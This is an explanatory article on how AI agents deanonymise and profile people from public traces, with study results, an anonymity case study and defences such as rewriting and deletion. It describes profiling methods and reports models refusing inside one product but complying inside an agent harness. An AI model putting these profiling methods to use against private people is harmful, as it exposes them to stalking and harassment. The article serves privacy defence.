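Before publishing interviews or posts, organizations can test whether an AI agent can identify the people in them. Lermen and colleagues suggest this test because nobody can reliably withdraw a dataset after its release. Li asked Anthropic to take its interviews down, at least temporarily, and to explain the risk to participants before asking for their consent again.

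Users have fewer options. Lermen and colleagues advise them to ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts and, if so, to assume an AI agent probably could too. Daniel Paleka, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that people can no longer count on being safe because nobody would spend hours or days investigating them. In the same article, Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that posting even a little identifying information might let somebody connect an account to its owner, even where nobody seems to be trying to unmask anyone.

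Joanne can apply this advice by comparing her two accounts as an attacker would. She should list the distinctive details that her pseudonymous account shares with her other account or with any page under her real name, starting with the rarest. She can keep "nurse", because it fits thousands of people, but she should mention the MP3 player from her student days on only one of the accounts.

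## What AI agents find when they search the whole web

Joanne's nursing account uses a pseudonym, but her hospital badge shows her real name. A patient who remembers that name, or her manager, can give it to an AI agent and ask for everything else about her, including where she lives, who her relatives are and which other accounts are hers. Her pseudonym protects her less against this search than against an ordinary search engine, because the agent can connect the two names through several smaller links even if no page mentions both.

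The agent first searches for Joanne's name together with a detail that distinguishes her from other people with the same name, such as her town. It reads the results, searches for any new leads it finds in them, and repeats. A race result might lead to her running club, the club's website to her old handle "joruns86", and the handle to years of forum posts. If one of those posts mentions the MP3 player that also appears on her nursing account, the agent has a reason to connect the two accounts.

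### Dossiers on 140 volunteers

Lermen and colleagues gave an agent web search and had it look for the names behind pseudonymous posts. Some of the same researchers later built an agent that starts from a name and writes a dossier, using only sources that anyone can query online (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*).

Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, published on the Russian site SecurityLab, that the agent used social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, some of which search data from past leaks. The agent had no access to closed government or company systems.

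The researchers produced dossiers on about 140 people who had agreed beforehand. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Eighty-nine of the volunteers read their dossiers in full and answered questions about them. On average, they rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10, and their median estimate of the time a person would need to do the same work was 30 hours. About 80% saw at least one fact in their dossier that they thought was extremely hard to find, and the median number of surprising finds was 11.

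According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, 27% of the volunteers thought the information in the dossiers could seriously harm them or people close to them. The researchers have not released the agent, because others could misuse it.

### Addresses, affairs and hidden accounts

The agent found volunteers' home addresses. One volunteer was sure their address appeared nowhere online and concluded that the agent must have worked it out. Another learned that the agent had found a social media account they had long used anonymously.

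The agent worked out when one volunteer had been with a former partner and with the current one, and found that the two periods overlapped. The volunteer confirmed the affair, which they had believed was well hidden. In another dossier, the agent reported that the volunteer's father had disappeared years ago, which most of the volunteer's friends didn't know. Other dossiers mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution and a family tie to a senior military officer.

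Several of these secrets were partly about other people, such as the relative in the institution, who had not volunteered. The agent also often relied on material that relatives and acquaintances had posted. A dossier on Joanne may therefore also expose her sister, even if both have been careful since.

The agent also did more than read search results. Git, a tool programmers often use, records the time of each change they make, usually with their time zone. Paleka and colleagues report that the agent inferred people's time zones from these records. It also tried many possible subdomains, the prefixes in web addresses such as "photos" in photos.example.com. A search engine may never list a page that no other page links to, but anyone who guesses its address can open it unless it requires a password. Joanne should therefore put a password on her family's photo site rather than rely on nobody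 guessing the address.

### The comparison with private investigators

The volunteers' estimate of 30 hours is only a guess, since most people have never compiled a dossier. So the researchers also hired three professional investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent had to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as their families, romantic relationships and homes. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

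| Who searched | Questions answered correctly | Average cost per investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, in about four hours | 55% | $284 |
| Agent with a small budget | 55% | $16 |
| Agent with a larger budget | 78% | $70 |

The 88 questions covered seven people, with about 12 or 13 questions each. The investigators cost about $41 per correct answer, and the agent with the small budget cost about $2.30. With the larger budget, each additional correct answer cost about $19, much more than the agent's earlier ones but less than half the investigators' average. The agent answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could.

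The sample had only seven people, so one unusual person could change the result a lot. If the researchers had added an eighth volunteer with the same number of questions and no useful traces online, the agent's score would have dropped from 78% to about 68%. The cost advantage is more convincing, because even a large error in the estimate would be unlikely to erase a factor of 18.

The investigators in the test also could not do much of their normal work, such as interviewing witnesses, visiting places and using offline records. A good investigator might learn more from one conversation with Joanne's neighbour than from four hours online. The result therefore shows that the agent is better value for online research, but not that it can replace an investigator. For most people, though, online research is the greater risk, because nobody is likely to pay an investigator to question their neighbours.

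At these prices, Joanne's manager could spend about $6,000 on dossiers for all 60 people who work nights at the hospital. Investigators would charge about $130,000 for the same job, at 30 hours per dossier. For a bulk collector, $100 per person would still be too expensive, since a million dossiers would cost $100 million. But it could use cheaper methods to choose a few thousand interesting people and pay for dossiers only on them.

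### Errors in the dossiers

About 97% of the volunteers who assessed their dossiers found at least one mistake. In one case, the agent identified a family cat's Facebook page as the profile of the volunteer's sister.

That 97% makes the dossiers look less reliable than they are, because a long text has many chances to be wrong. When the researchers checked the dossiers of 20 volunteers in detail, they found about 3% of the statements to be false and could not settle another 2%. If each statement independently has a 3% chance of being false, a dossier with 115 statements has a 97% chance of containing at least one error, since 0.97^115 is about 0.03. A text of 12,800 words probably contains more statements than that.

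Even a dossier with few errors can do a lot of damage. The volunteers thought that 13% of the false statements they assessed could cause serious harm. In a dossier of 300 statements, about nine will be false, and on average about one of those could cause serious harm. One dossier included a false claim that a volunteer had exaggerated their achievements, which the volunteer said could ruin a career.

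Such errors may also be hard to spot. If Joanne's manager reads 20 facts about her that he knows to be true, he will probably believe the next one, even if it is about a different Joanne Tisdale. The agent compares its sources, and it detected false details that the researchers had planted about one volunteer. But it can't check the result with Joanne, and a manager who ordered the dossier in secret won't do so.

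### Three levels of exposure

A cheaper agent produced similar results in May 2026. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a program called IcebergExplorer on 30 consenting researchers, each the first author of a paper at a recent computer science conference. The program received only each person's full name and main employer or university.

Chen and colleagues divide what such a program can find into three levels, depending on how much work it takes.

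| Level | How an observer finds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly identifiable information | A search for keywords | An e-mail address on a staff page |
| Contextually inferred information | Reading between the lines of one source | A city, from a remark about a local traffic rule |
| Aggregated mosaic information | Combining several sources, none of which contains the answer | The owner of a pseudonymous account |

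The example for the third level is a young researcher who posts under a pseudonym. The researcher shares a screenshot of an e-mail accepting a paper for S&P 2025, a computer security conference, and calls it their first. The screenshot doesn't show the name or other sensitive details. Another post recommends food near campus, and the platform displays the city the researcher posts from.

An agent can combine these clues in three steps:

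1. The city has only one university, so the remark about the campus reveals where the researcher works.
2. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers with their authors and universities.
3. The agent looks for a paper whose first author comes from that university, and finds the researcher's name.

The third step identifies one person only if the list has a single first author from the university. If there are four, the agent needs another clue, such as a remark about the paper's subject. But it has already narrowed the candidates from everyone in the city to four people.

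The masking failed because it hid the name but still showed which list it was on. Joanne would make the same mistake if she posted a half-marathon certificate with her name blacked out, because the race's website lists every finisher by time. Cropping the certificate wouldn't help if her finishing time were still visible. She could safely write that she had finished a race, as long as she didn't say which one or when.

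### How IcebergExplorer works

The program uses what it already knows to decide what to search for next. If it learns that someone studied computer science, for example, it may look for them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then goes through the results in several stages:

1. A language model scores each search result by how relevant it is, how much new information it contains and how likely it is to lead to something valuable.
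2. The program opens only the promising pages and extracts the parts about the target, as well as images and links.
3. The model checks again that the page is about the right person.
4. It adds new facts to the profile, updates outdated ones and deletes any that later evidence contradicts.
5. It looks for gaps in the profile and for conclusions that follow only from several facts together, then starts another round.

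The early filtering takes far less computing time than reading every page in full. The deletions help prevent the program from collecting facts about other people with the same name.

The researchers checked every fact by hand. The table shows averages per person.

| Who searched | Facts found | Share correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| GPT-4o with ordinary web search and reasoning | 9 | 92% | 5 minutes |
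| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |

The same model found nearly eight times as many facts inside the program as it did with ordinary web search, so the program's loop, and not just the model, creates much of the danger. The program found the most facts with GPT-4.1, but about 21 per person were false, compared with 7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

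Chen and colleagues summarize their results as over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for less than $3. That is true of the version with GPT-4o, but the version with Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than twice as long. All three models were old by the end of 2026, so an attacker with a current model could probably do better.

The researchers chose academics, which they call a worst case, because academics leave many public traces. A scientist has a staff page, a list of publications and often a photograph from each conference. Joanne may have only a few race results and a line in the hospital newsletter, so an agent would find fewer than 96 facts about her. The human experts also spent only 18 minutes on each person, so the 15 facts they found are a poor guide to what an investigator could find in a day.

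### Meta's Muse and people who never used it

Observers can use an existing agent instead of building their own. In autumn 2026, journalists at the news outlet Hunterbrook spent two days testing Muse, Meta's personal assistant (Antipov, 2026, *Цукерберг собрал идеальный комбайн для деанона, назвав новинку умным помощником*). They asked it to find people in sensitive groups, including undocumented immigrants, transgender teachers, Iranian dissidents and US immigration agents.

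Muse returned between 10 and 100 accounts for each request. It used posts, comments, profile descriptions, and current and former handles on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Sometimes it added results from the web and gave a person's full name or employer.

These searches started with a trait instead of a name. A manager who had never heard of Joanne's nursing account could in principle ask such an assistant for people who complain about staffing at his hospital. He would then have a list of suspects without reading any posts himself.

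The journalists also tested whether Muse could identify the owners of obscure and pseudonymous accounts. It named one person whom news reports had kept anonymous because the person feared persecution, and it linked several pseudonymous accounts to a single owner. It also matched a protected Instagram profile to a real person using the profile's handle and information from the open web.

The last result shows a weakness in protecting an account while keeping an old handle. Muse also used former handles, so changing the handle may not fix it. Joanne would be safer opening a new account.

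Unlike most assistants, Muse can search the content of Meta's own networks. Meta doesn't offer outside companies a general way to search Facebook and Instagram posts, so their assistants have to rely on what search engines have found. Limits on scraping would therefore give users less protection, because the company that could impose them also runs Muse.

Hunterbrook's tests showed that Muse could make these connections, but they didn't measure how often it was right. A list of 100 supposed dissidents may include many people who only shared a news article, and someone planning to harass dissidents might target them anyway.

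Meta says it designed Muse with security and privacy in mind. Each user's Muse runs in its own virtual machine, which is an isolated computer environment. Another agent, Sentinel, monitors its internet connections and should ask for permission before sensitive actions. These measures mainly protect the user and do little for the people Muse searches for or the contacts on whom, as Hutchinson reported, it keeps notes.

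In September 2026, an outside researcher found a vulnerability that could have let an attacker access another user's virtual machine, including the e-mails and files stored there. Meta responded by strengthening the security warnings in Muse.

Other companies are building similar tools for professional users. Clearview AI, known for selling facial recognition to police, has tested a tool that can expand a facial recognition match into possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts, according to Lacsina in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. With such a tool, someone could search for a protester using a photograph, without knowing the protester's name.

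### Whether assistants should refuse

Meta's terms prohibit people from using its AI services to violate privacy or carry out surveillance. Muse sometimes refused the journalists' requests because of the risk of profiling or harassment, but it did so inconsistently and often fulfilled requests that broke the rule.

ChatGPT's refusals have been inconsistent in a different way. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes requests to profile individuals, infer home addresses and classify people by political ideology. In some cases, ChatGPT described a general method but added a disclaimer or declined to provide working software. Such an answer could still teach a beginner what kinds of sources to look for.

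Chen and colleagues found that several models refused mostly when they had little to reveal. Without web access, Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of requests to profile someone, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro refused 70%. With web access, both answered every request. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request in its Deep Research mode, but only 3% when it ran inside IcebergExplorer. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may no longer apply, but the Gemini results show that the same model can refuse far more often in one product than in another.

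Of the volunteers who assessed their dossiers, 42% thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, 14% thought they should usually help, and 44% chose neither. The volunteers had just read thousands of words about themselves, which may have made them more cautious than people who have only searched for others.

Chen and colleagues asked 60 people to rate how invasive different kinds of information were, and the ratings rose with each of the three levels. Participants disagreed more about whether investigating public information invades privacy at all, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion".

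One explanation is that people judge whether information is used in the setting for which someone shared it. This idea is called contextual integrity, and Chen and colleagues rely on it. For example, nobody objects when a university publishes the names of scholarship winners to congratulate them. If a stranger combines that page with a winner's photographs and running times to work out where she will be on Thursday, the facts are still public, but neither she nor the university expected this use.

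People also have good reasons to investigate others. Journalists find out who is behind a fraudulent company or a network of fake accounts. Tenants check whether a landlord owns the flat, and families look for relatives they have lost touch with. A woman who has left a violent partner may need to know whether he has moved to her town. An assistant that refused every question about a named person would help none of these people, while wealthy people could still hire investigators.

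An assistant can't verify why a user wants information about someone. A violent partner can claim to be the victim, and a stalker can claim to be a journalist, so it makes more sense to judge a request by what the user wants to know than by why they want it. Asking whether a builder has a licence or a politician owns shares in a company is a limited question about that person's public role. A request for a private person's address, daily routine and relationships is dangerous whatever reason the user gives, and assistants should normally refuse it.

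This rule would sometimes stop legitimate work. A reporter investigating a private person who launders money may need that person's address and relationships. News organizations could have verified accounts with fewer restrictions, but a freelancer or a reporter in a dictatorship might be unable to prove their identity without putting themselves at risk.

Refusals won't stop people who run their own models, but they are still useful against someone like Joanne's manager, who might ask an assistant he already has but wouldn't spend a weekend setting up his own agent.

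Paleka and colleagues recommend that AI companies treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as serious misuse, and test models for this ability before release, as they do for hacking. The test would have to cover the whole product, because a model without web access might pass and then become dangerous once the company connects it to a search engine or a social network.

Platforms have been slow to respond to earlier warnings. Chen and colleagues reviewed ten large social media platforms with AI features and found that half explicitly used people's published data to produce AI answers. They also found that AI search tools sometimes still showed profiles with details such as phone numbers after the original posts were gone. They reported these problems to the platforms concerned, but only one indicated that it intended to act.

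One of the better reasons to allow such requests is that people can use them to search for themselves, and Chen and colleagues designed their program partly for this purpose. Joanne can give an assistant her full name and town and ask what a stranger could find out about her. She should leave her pseudonym out of the request, because including it would create the link she wants to avoid. If the assistant finds her nursing account anyway, she can ask which pages it used to make the connection.

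### What the law says about compiling public facts

In the European Union, information doesn't lose its legal protection just because it is public. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Chen and colleagues understate this scope when they write that the GDPR still bases protection on explicit identifiers. A dossier of public facts about Joanne would be personal data, and so would posts under a pseudonym if someone could reasonably trace them to her.

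If Joanne lived in the EU, an employer who compiled such a dossier would need a legal basis and would normally have to inform her within a month. Stricter rules apply to information about health, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless people have clearly made it public themselves. EU countries must also provide exemptions for journalism.

The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. A former partner who has an agent investigate Joanne for his own use might therefore be exempt, although laws against stalking or harassment could still apply. The company that runs the agent can't rely on this exemption, because providing a service to millions of people isn't a household activity.

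In 2014, the EU's highest court issued the best-known European ruling on compiled public facts. Google searches for the name of a Spanish man, Mario Costeja González, had brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property over debts. The court ruled that Google could be required to remove such links from searches for a person's name, even if the newspaper could lawfully keep its page online. It reasoned that search results for a name let anyone build a more or less detailed profile of that person, which would otherwise be very difficult.

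That reasoning applies even more strongly to AI agents than to search engines, because an agent writes the profile itself. But removing a link is less effective against agents, because it affects only searches for the person's name. An agent can still reach the page through an old handle, an employer or a relative.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Supreme Court recognized practical obscurity in 1989, but in a case about whether the government had to release its own compilation of records. American courts have discussed the "mosaic theory", under which many individually harmless observations can together amount to a search that requires a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court generally required police to get a warrant for a person's historical phone location records, partly because they reveal so much about the person's life. Neither practical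 obscurity nor the mosaic theory prevents an employer or a stranger from compiling what is already online.

Some narrower American laws do apply to private companies. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that sells background reports to employers must follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, and people can dispute mistakes. These rules generally don't cover an employer who searches the web himself, so Joanne might have fewer rights if her manager used his own AI agent than if he bought a report.

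California's privacy law gives people rights over the data that larger businesses hold about them, including inferences, but not over information they have made available to the general public. This exception doesn't apply to information someone has restricted to a specific audience, so protecting an account can strengthen its owner's legal position as well as hide the posts.

Paleka and colleagues warn that without legal limits, AI will give governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy. EU law already sets such limits, but Joanne can only invoke them if she learns that a dossier exists. An agent that reads public pages leaves few traces she could notice, and if a manager breaks the rule by not telling her, she loses her main chance of finding out.

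## Rewriting, deleting and planting false details

Joanne may never learn that someone has compiled a dossier on her, so it makes sense to limit what her posts reveal. She can rewrite a post before publishing it, delete old posts, start again under a new name, or add false details to mislead an observer. Rewriting works only if she notices the clues in a post, and most people miss many of them.

### How well people spot and remove clues

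In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short texts from SynthPAI, the dataset of comments by fictional people. Each text let a language model infer one of eight traits, such as the author's age or occupation. The participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight traits, without knowing that the text revealed only one.

On average, participants recognized the revealed trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% recognized the trait in all four texts they saw, and 14% missed it in all four. The researchers found no link between these scores and how often participants used chatbots.

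Some of the texts make the participants look worse at spotting leaks than they were. According to the dataset, "Finally mastered sorting laundry correctly!" reveals that the author is single, but a married person could have written it too. On the other hand, the participants knew they were looking for leaks, while someone typing a quick post after a night shift isn't looking for them.

The researchers then told the participants which trait each text revealed and asked them to hide it without changing the meaning. In 28% of cases, a model could no longer infer the trait from the new version. Given the same information, ChatGPT succeeded with 50% of the texts. Rescriber, a tool that detects personal information in messages to chatbots, succeeded with 24% when it used placeholders and 12% when it used more general words.

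Rescriber's percentages cover only the 78% of texts in which it found anything to change. If the other texts count as failures, it hid the trait in about 19% and 9% of all texts. There were only 32 texts, so ChatGPT's 50% means about 16 successes, and its success rate on another set of texts could easily be a third or two-thirds.

Outside a survey, nobody tells Joanne which trait to hide, so she has to notice the leak herself. If people notice 48% of leaks and can fix 28% of those, they will make only about 13% of revealing texts safe. The true figure could be higher, because people who notice a leak may be better than average at fixing it.

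The researchers also studied what people had changed in 124 of the rewrites. Some rewrites combined several methods.

| Method | Share of rewrites that used it | How often those rewrites hid the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording, same facts | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting the revealing words | 33% | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 19% | 67% |
| Making the statement ambiguous | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant information | 10% | 58% |

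These success rates are higher than people in general would achieve, because the researchers deliberately chose similar numbers of successful and failed rewrites. The last two rows also cover only 14 and 12 rewrites. But the gap between the first row and the others makes sense, since rewording leaves the clue in place.

Replacing a name with a more general term may not hide a location if the remaining details fit only a few places. One text described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace", but few famous palaces have such a ghost, so a model could still infer the city. One participant hid the city by calling the palace a "local ghost story spot", changing the monarch to a man, and leaving out the ornate halls.

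### Rewriting in a loop

Text anonymization means rewriting a text so that it no longer reveals who wrote it, while keeping what it says. A language model can help because it can look for clues the way an attacker would. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, introduced a method that works in a loop:

1. One model plays the attacker. It guesses the author's traits and explains which words led to each guess.
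2. Another model rewrites those words.
3. The attacker reads the new version and guesses again.

The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the attacker has nothing left to guess. Later versions add a model that checks whether the text is still readable and has kept its meaning.

Unlike software that deletes names and places, the loop can catch a clue such as "hook turn", because the attacker explains that the phrase suggests Melbourne. Staab and colleagues tested the loop with 13 models on real and synthetic comments. It hid more than commercial anonymization tools and left the text more useful. In a study, 50 participants clearly preferred the language models' versions.

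How much to remove depends on the author's purpose. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) argues that no single strategy suits every need, and that choosing how much meaning to give up for privacy is a judgement about risk. The method in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) removes only the clues that a message doesn't need. With this method, Joanne could remove mentions of her sister but keep the fact that she is a nurse, without which her account would be pointless.

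#### A small model that does all the work

The loop works best with a powerful model, which usually runs on a company's servers, so the user has to send that company the text she wants to keep private. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model to perform every role in the loop on the user's own device. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, on examples by the larger GPT-4o. The model then wrote several versions of each text and learned from those that scored best.

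The privacy part of the score is:

privacy = α × (1 − g/n) + β × (1 − c)

Here n is the number of traits to hide, g is how many of them the attacker still guesses with confidence, and c is its average confidence in those guesses. The weights α and β add to 1. If both are 0.5 and the attacker still guesses two of eight traits with an average confidence of 60%, the score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.575. A second score measures how well the text keeps its meaning.

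Without further rules, the small model raised its score by writing nearly empty texts, which revealed nothing but didn't help the user. The researchers therefore rejected any version that was less than half or more than twice as long as the original, or that lost too much of its meaning.

When the researchers penalized the model only for the attacker's correct guesses, it kept the clue and reworded it just enough to make the attacker guess wrong. A stronger attacker still guessed correctly. Penalizing the model for every confident guess, right or wrong, forced it to remove the clue.

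They tested the new model on 723 comments from SynthPAI and 500 harder texts, with a much stronger model, GLM-5, as the attacker. The new model balanced privacy and meaning better than SEAL, an earlier small model trained for the same task. It also removed considerably more private information than the loop did with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5, with a similar or better overall balance. It cost about 1% as much to run as GPT-4o.

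These tests used short texts about invented people. A real observer can read Joanne's whole posting history, where one forgotten post may contain the clue she removed from another. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) raises the more basic objection that rewriting only reduces the clues available to a model and doesn't stop anyone from asking it to profile the author.

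### One post, two rounds

Suppose Joanne has written a post about short staffing and runs it through the loop before publishing it.

| Version | Text | What the attacker can guess |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Two of us for 28 patients again last night, and the lift's been dead since the flood, so I pushed a bed up the old ramp with my bad back. Home by the river, then straight to my sister's dress fitting." | A nurse with a back injury, in a riverside town that recently flooded, whose sister is about to marry |
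| After round 1 | "Two of us for 28 patients again last night, and the lift's still broken, so I pushed a bed the long way round. Then I had a family event to get to." | A nurse who was on duty last night on a ward with 28 patients and a broken lift |
| After round 2 | "Too few of us on shift again, and broken equipment is making it worse." | Somebody who works shifts, probably in health care |

The first round removes the flood, the river, the back and the wedding, which a stranger could use to find Joanne's town or name, and leaves her complaint intact. But her manager knows which lift is broken and who worked last night, so he can still narrow the author down to two people.

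The second round also protects her from the manager, but it removes the number of patients, which is the detail a journalist or inspector would need most. Thousands of people could have written the final version, and readers would learn almost nothing from it.

Joanne can do better by deciding for herself what the post is for. If she waits a few weeks and writes "On several nights this winter, each nurse on my ward had 14 patients", she keeps the evidence and leaves out the date, the size of the ward and the lift. She could give a journalist the other details privately.

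### How much a sanitized text still reveals

A text without names can still reveal a lot to someone who already knows a little about the person it describes. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested this on conversations with ChatGPT and on MedQA, a collection of patient descriptions from US medical licensing exams. The researchers gave an attacker three reworded facts about a person, and the attacker looked for the sanitized record that best fitted them. The researchers then measured how much of the original information that record still contained.

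After a commercial Microsoft tool removed the identifiers from the patient descriptions, the attacker could still infer 74% of the information. This figure is the share of information inferred, not the share of patients identified. A high figure was to be expected because medical descriptions consist largely of symptoms and test results, which such a tool is supposed to keep.

A colleague who knows about Joanne's back, her runs and her sister's wedding could also recognize her account from those three details, and would then attribute everything else on it to her.

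Stronger protection can make a text useless. Xin and colleagues also generated artificial patient descriptions using differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much any single record can influence the published data. This protected the originals best, but a model answered the exam questions less accurately with these descriptions than with no description.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no method of sanitizing text can guarantee privacy, because whether a detail is private depends on the context. A program can't detect that "the long way round" means something to one manager, and removing everything that might matter to somebody could leave almost no text. The paper accepts that sanitizing can reduce the risk by an unknown amount. The newer methods reduce it further, but the same objection applies to them.

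### Estimating how many people still fit

Before deciding what to remove, Joanne can estimate the size of her anonymity set. A language model can help by listing the details and suggesting how common each one is. The calculation is:

people who fit = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

N is the number of people the observer starts with, p₁ is the share of them who fit the first detail, p₂ is the share of those who also fit the second, and so on. So for a nurse who works nights, the model should estimate the share of nurses who work nights, not the share of all people who do.

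| Detail | Share of the people left | People who fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the region | | 3,000,000 |
| Nurse | 1 in 100 | 30,000 |
| Works nights | 1 in 6 | 5,000 |
| In her forties | 1 in 4 | 1,250 |
| Has a bad back | 1 in 5 | 250 |
| Runs regularly | 1 in 10 | 25 |

The answer of 25 looks more precise than it is. Joanne might find the number of nurses in official statistics, but she or the model has to guess how many of them run. If each of the five shares could be off by a factor of 2, the final number could be off by as much as a factor of 2⁵, or 32. The true number could be anywhere from 1, meaning only Joanne, to 800.

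Errors in both directions partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, a typical combined error is a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7, which puts the answer between roughly 5 and 120. Joanne still can't tell from that range whether she is safe.

The shares are more useful for deciding which detail to fix first. A detail that fits 1 person in 1,000 is much rarer than one that fits 1 in 10, even if both guesses are wrong by a factor of 2, so removing the rarer one enlarges the anonymity set far more.

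Xin and colleagues mention that such counts are also difficult because people can express the same fact in many ways, which makes it hard to decide which words count as an identifying detail. A model that lists "bad back" may overlook "I can't lift my nephew any more". An estimate based on 3 million people also doesn't show how easily Joanne's manager could identify her, because the manager starts with only the 60 people who work nights.

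### Deleting posts and starting again

Deleting a post works best against people who haven't seen it yet. If Joanne's manager opens her profile next month, he won't see what she removed today. Anyone who already has a copy can keep using it.

| Copy that may remain | Who can use it | What Joanne can do |
|---|---|---|
| Search result or archived page | Anyone who searches for it | Ask the search engine and the archive to remove it |
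| Collections of scraped posts | Anyone who has downloaded them | Very little, unless she can find and contact whoever publishes them |
| Quotes, replies and screenshots | The people who made them and their readers | Ask those people to delete them |
| A trained language model | Anyone who asks the model | Nothing for models that companies have already released |
| The platform's backups and logs | The platform, and courts or agencies that can demand them | Check how long the platform keeps deleted data |

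Deleting an account doesn't always delete its posts. On Reddit, they stay online without the username, so a user who wants them removed has to delete them before deleting the account. A Mastodon server sends other servers a request to delete their copies, but it can't force them to comply.

Deleting only the riskiest posts can also draw attention to them. Someone with an older copy of the profile can compare it with the current one and see which posts Joanne wanted to hide. If she removes everything older than a certain date, or several harmless posts along with each risky one, the deletions reveal less.

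A new account starts without Joanne's old mistakes, but it doesn't help much if she writes about the same things. Lermen and colleagues matched many Reddit histories across a one-year gap, and they matched film fans far more often when both accounts discussed the same films. If Joanne complains about a broken lift on both her old and new accounts, an observer doesn't need her name to connect them.

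Moving to a new account can provide more clues. If one account disappears on Monday and another with the same opinions appears on Tuesday, the timing suggests that one person owns both. Following the same 40 accounts or telling old followers where to find the new profile also suggests this. Waiting longer and posting about different subjects would make the accounts harder to match, but the owner would also lose the readers who trusted the old one.

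Some people open a new account every year. Suppose each year of posting carries a 10% chance of a mistake that reveals Joanne's name. Over five years, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, whether she uses one account or five. But a mistake on a single account exposes everything she has written under the pseudonym up to then, while a mistake on one of five yearly accounts that nobody can link exposes at most one year of posts.

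New accounts therefore limit the damage from a mistake but don't make mistakes less likely. They limit the damage only if Joanne also changes what she writes about, because otherwise an observer may be able to link all five accounts and recover the whole history.

### Planting false details

Another approach is to leave the true posts online and add false ones. Paleka and colleagues tested this on one volunteer in their December 2026 dossier study. According to 爱范儿, they planted false information that they could later remove. They thanked a nonexistent girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, put a false birth year and home town on social media profiles, and slightly changed the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. They wanted to see whether this would mislead their AI agent or use up its budget.

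Most of the volunteer's obfuscation failed. The agent compared its sources and wrote in the dossier that the volunteer was engaged in "deliberate light obfuscation". Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, causing the agent to spend about 5% more of its budget on checking. If that dossier cost about $100, the average in the study, the extra checking cost about $5.

One volunteer can't show how well false details work in general. Somebody who publishes papers and has a LinkedIn profile probably appears on many pages that can contradict a false birth year. Joanne's pseudonymous account may be the only source about its owner, so if she writes there that she trained in another city, the agent may find nothing to contradict it and believe her.

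A false detail protects Joanne much less from an observer who already suspects her. Suppose two details on the account are true of her, and each is true of only 1 in 100 other people. If the details are independent, together they multiply the odds that she is the author by 100 × 100, or 10,000. She then adds a false birthplace. The observer thinks there is a 10% chance that an author would lie about this, while 95% of other authors would have a different birthplace from hers anyway. The mismatch multiplies the odds by 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, so they are still about 1,050 times as high as they were before the observer considered any of these details. Removing one of the two true details instead would have left them only 100 times as high.

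The training of the small model in *GRASP* supports the same conclusion. A disguised clue worked against a weak attacker but not a strong one, and Joanne can't know which model an observer will use next year.

False details can also hurt other people. If Joanne writes that she is 52 and has twins, and this happens to be true of a colleague on nights, the manager may blame that colleague. A journalist who discovers one invented detail may stop believing the staffing figures. Joanne can avoid both problems by leaving out her age, and she won't have to remember what she made up.

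### Which model to use for a self-check

A language model can find clues that Joanne has overlooked. But if she uses one under her own name, the provider has a record that connects her to the pseudonym, as it does when she rewrites posts in a chatbot. If she submits drafts or protected posts, the provider also learns what they say.

An AI assistant may keep what Joanne tells it after the conversation ends. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of the privacy risks of assistants that remember earlier chats, initially selected nine with this feature, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped the feature during the study. Because memory features can change, Joanne can check the current settings, turn memory off and use a temporary chat if the assistant offers one. The company may still keep temporary chats on its servers for a while. If she opens an account without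 her name or usual email address, the provider has less information to link to her, but it can still see her IP address unless she uses a VPN.

A user who checks her posts with a model on her own computer doesn't have to send them to anyone. But a local model is usually weaker than the best models an observer can use, so it may miss clues those models would find. She could check everything with the local model first, then give a stronger one only posts that are already public. Drafts and protected posts should stay on her computer.

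### The self-check, step by step

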